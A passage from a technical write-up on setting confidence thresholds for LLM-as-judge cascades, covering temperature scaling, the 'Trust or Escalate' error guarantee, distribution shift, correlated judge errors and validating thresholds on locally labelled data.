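| RewardBench | 0.235 | 0.032 | 93% | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 0.283 | 0.049 | 92% | 81.8% | 80.9% |
| RewardBench 2, four answers | 0.402 | 0.061 | 100% | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| RM-Bench | 0.343 | 0.042 | 95% | 74.1% | 74.9% |
| JudgeBench | 0.354 | 0.062 | 98% | 61.5% | 61.3% |
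| HaluEval | 0.255 | 0.060 | 100% | 74.5% | 74.5% |

The fitted temperature was 20.1, which lowers a confidence of 0.99 in a choice between two answers to 0.56. The lower confidence is reasonable for a judge that is right about half the time, but it leaves almost no verdicts worth accepting.

The cascade had to send on so much because the 97% rule limited how far its accuracy could fall below Qwen3-32B's. Qwen3-32B scored 86.8% on RewardBench, so the cascade could lose only about 2.6 points, but CLM was about 32 points less accurate. If the cascade kept CLM's verdicts at random, it could keep only about 8% of them before losing too much accuracy. It could have kept more if CLM's confidence had better separated correct verdicts from wrong ones, but the AUROC was only 0.59 on RewardBench and close to 0.5, which is chance, on RM-Bench and HaluEval.

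One temperature probably worked on all six tests because CLM was a weak judge on all of them. JEV's accuracy varied more, and Li and colleagues found best-fitting temperatures of 0.65 for RewardBench, 2.15 for JudgeBench and 4.45 for HaluEval. The first raises JEV's confidence and the other two lower it, so none of the three would suit every benchmark. Even when the team applied each temperature to new items from the same benchmark, it helped only on HaluEval, perhaps because they had fitted each one on 64 items or fewer.

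### What "Trust or Escalate" guarantees

Some methods give a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let the user choose a maximum error rate α and a small probability δ that the method will fail. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold λ then satisfies

$$P(\text{verdict matches the human label} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

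The method starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step on a set of labelled items. At each step, it counts the $n$ accepted verdicts and the $k$ wrong ones among them, and calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors:

$$R^{+} = \text{the largest } R \text{ for which } P(\text{Binomial}(n,R)\le k)\ge\delta$$

It stops before this upper bound exceeds α. Suppose α and δ are both 0.1. If 12 of 200 accepted verdicts are wrong, the upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. If 16 are wrong, the upper bound is about 11%, so the threshold fails even though the observed error rate is only 8%.

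In a cascade, each judge gets its own threshold, based on the items that earlier judges left undecided. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. To keep the overall chance of failure at δ, the method divides δ equally among the judges.

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on votes from Chatbot Arena, with 500 labelled items and a target of 85% agreement with people. Over 1,000 random splits, the cascade met the target 91% of the time and gave a verdict on 63% of the items. Accepting every verdict to which GPT-4 assigned a probability of at least 0.85 met the target in only 0.1% of the splits. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from its observed error rate, without the upper bound, met the target in 54%.

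### How a change of difficulty breaks the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that the labelled items and the new ones come from the same distribution. Suppose a judge's threshold accepts 80% of its right verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones, on both an easy set and a hard one. If $a$ is the judge's accuracy, the error rate among accepted verdicts is

$$\frac{0.3(1-a)}{0.8a+0.3(1-a)}$$

| For 1,000 pairs | Easy set | Hard set |
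|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 55% |
| Right verdicts accepted | 680 | 440 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 45 | 135 |
| Error among accepted verdicts | 6% | 23% |

With enough labelled items from the easy set, this threshold would meet a 10% error limit, but its error rate on the hard set is above 20%. The judge's AUROC could be identical on both sets, because it does not depend on how many verdicts are right. To stay within 10% on the hard set while accepting the same share of right verdicts, the judge could accept only 11% of its wrong ones.

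Jung and colleagues tested one change of distribution by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The cascade still met its target more than 90% of the time. But both groups of answers came from Chatbot Arena, so the questions were probably about equally hard. The result supports using a threshold on answers from new chatbots, but it doesn't show whether the threshold would work on much harder questions.

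The guarantee also covers only the average error rate over all accepted items. A mixed set can meet a 10% error limit with 2% errors on its easy part and 25% on its hard part. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) addresses both problems by setting a separate threshold for each known kind of input and a cautious one for unfamiliar inputs.

Errors may not fall steadily as a judge's confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports that this relationship can fail on new data. According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), it also fails when a judge has many answers to choose from, because the probability is spread thinly among them.

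### When the stronger judge makes the same mistakes

Passing a verdict to another judge helps only if that judge gets it right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three low-cost LLM judges on nine sets of human-rated work. When JEV was wrong and most confident, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent. Even with the best possible thresholds, cascades from JEV to these judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

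On JudgeBench, by contrast, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. JudgeBench questions have answers that a stronger model can work out, while most of the human-rated sets use scores on a scale, and models may share scoring habits that people do not. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated JEV's errors on those sets, so using a better judge may not be enough to correct them. People can handle the last stage instead. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge first searches the web for evidence, then refers the item to a person if it is still unsure.

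### Checking a threshold on local data

Li and colleagues recommend labelling about 100 items from the actual work and running both judges on all of them. For each possible threshold, the developer gives an item +1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. If $\bar{d}$ is the average of these values and $s$ is their standard deviation, the rule picks the lowest threshold for which

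$$\bar{d} - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

The second term accounts for sampling error when the sample is small. On 100 PPE pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, but the lower bound was −4.3 points, so the rule raised the threshold to 0.95. In simulations with 96 labels, thresholds chosen without the second term lost more than two points 44% of the time. The full rule reduced this to 5%, and separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench reduced it to 0.6%.

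The team then tested the rule live on 570 new pairs from PPE and from the part of JudgeBench written by Claude. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it passed on 74% of the pairs and cut the cost by only a quarter. The old threshold of 0.9 transferred fairly well in this case, since it would have lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, which is within sampling error.

The rule has a weakness when the cascade and the stronger judge are right on exactly the same items, as happened with both thresholds in the live test. The standard deviation is then zero, so the formula leaves no margin for sampling error. Even with no losses in 100 items, the true loss could plausibly be as high as 3 points. Ruling out a loss of 2 points would take about 150 items without a loss.

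Developers should also break the results down by difficulty. Li and colleagues sorted items by how many of 13 other judges got them wrong. JEV and GPT-6 were both almost perfect on items that all 13 got right, and both scored 9.6% on items that at least 10 got wrong. GPT-6 beat JEV by 13 to 15 points on items that 3 to 9 of the judges got wrong. A sample with few of these mid-difficulty items will give little evidence of whether the threshold is safe.

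The signed gap among accepted verdicts, which is their average confidence minus their accuracy, shows whether the same confidence still corresponds to the same accuracy. If accepted verdicts have an average confidence of 0.95 and 94% of them are right, the gap is +0.01. If average confidence stays the same on a new kind of work but only 80% are right, the gap is +0.15 and the old threshold is probably too low.

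The error rate among accepted verdicts also needs an interval. JEV made 7 errors in 123 confident verdicts on JudgeBench, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 11%. For CLM, a threshold set on RM-Bench produced no errors on the other benchmarks, but it accepted at most six items on any of them. With six verdicts and no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 39%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 accepted verdicts without an error. If the judge accepts 35% of items, as JEV did on JudgeBench, this means labelling about 170 items.

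A cascade should also beat one that sends the same share of items to the stronger judge at random, because a stronger judge raises accuracy even when the items are poorly chosen. On all 350 JudgeBench pairs, JEV's cascade reached 92.3% accuracy with a threshold of 0.9, compared with 89.0% for random choice at the same cost. On RM-Bench, choosing items by CLM's confidence did slightly worse than choosing them at random.

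Developers need to repeat these checks when the answers change, even if the questions stay the same. Among JEV's verdicts on RM-Bench with a confidence of at least 0.9, 1.5% were wrong when the correct answer was the more elaborate one, and 7.9% were wrong when it was the less elaborate one. A threshold set on older chatbots' answers could therefore be unsafe for a new chatbot with a more elaborate style.
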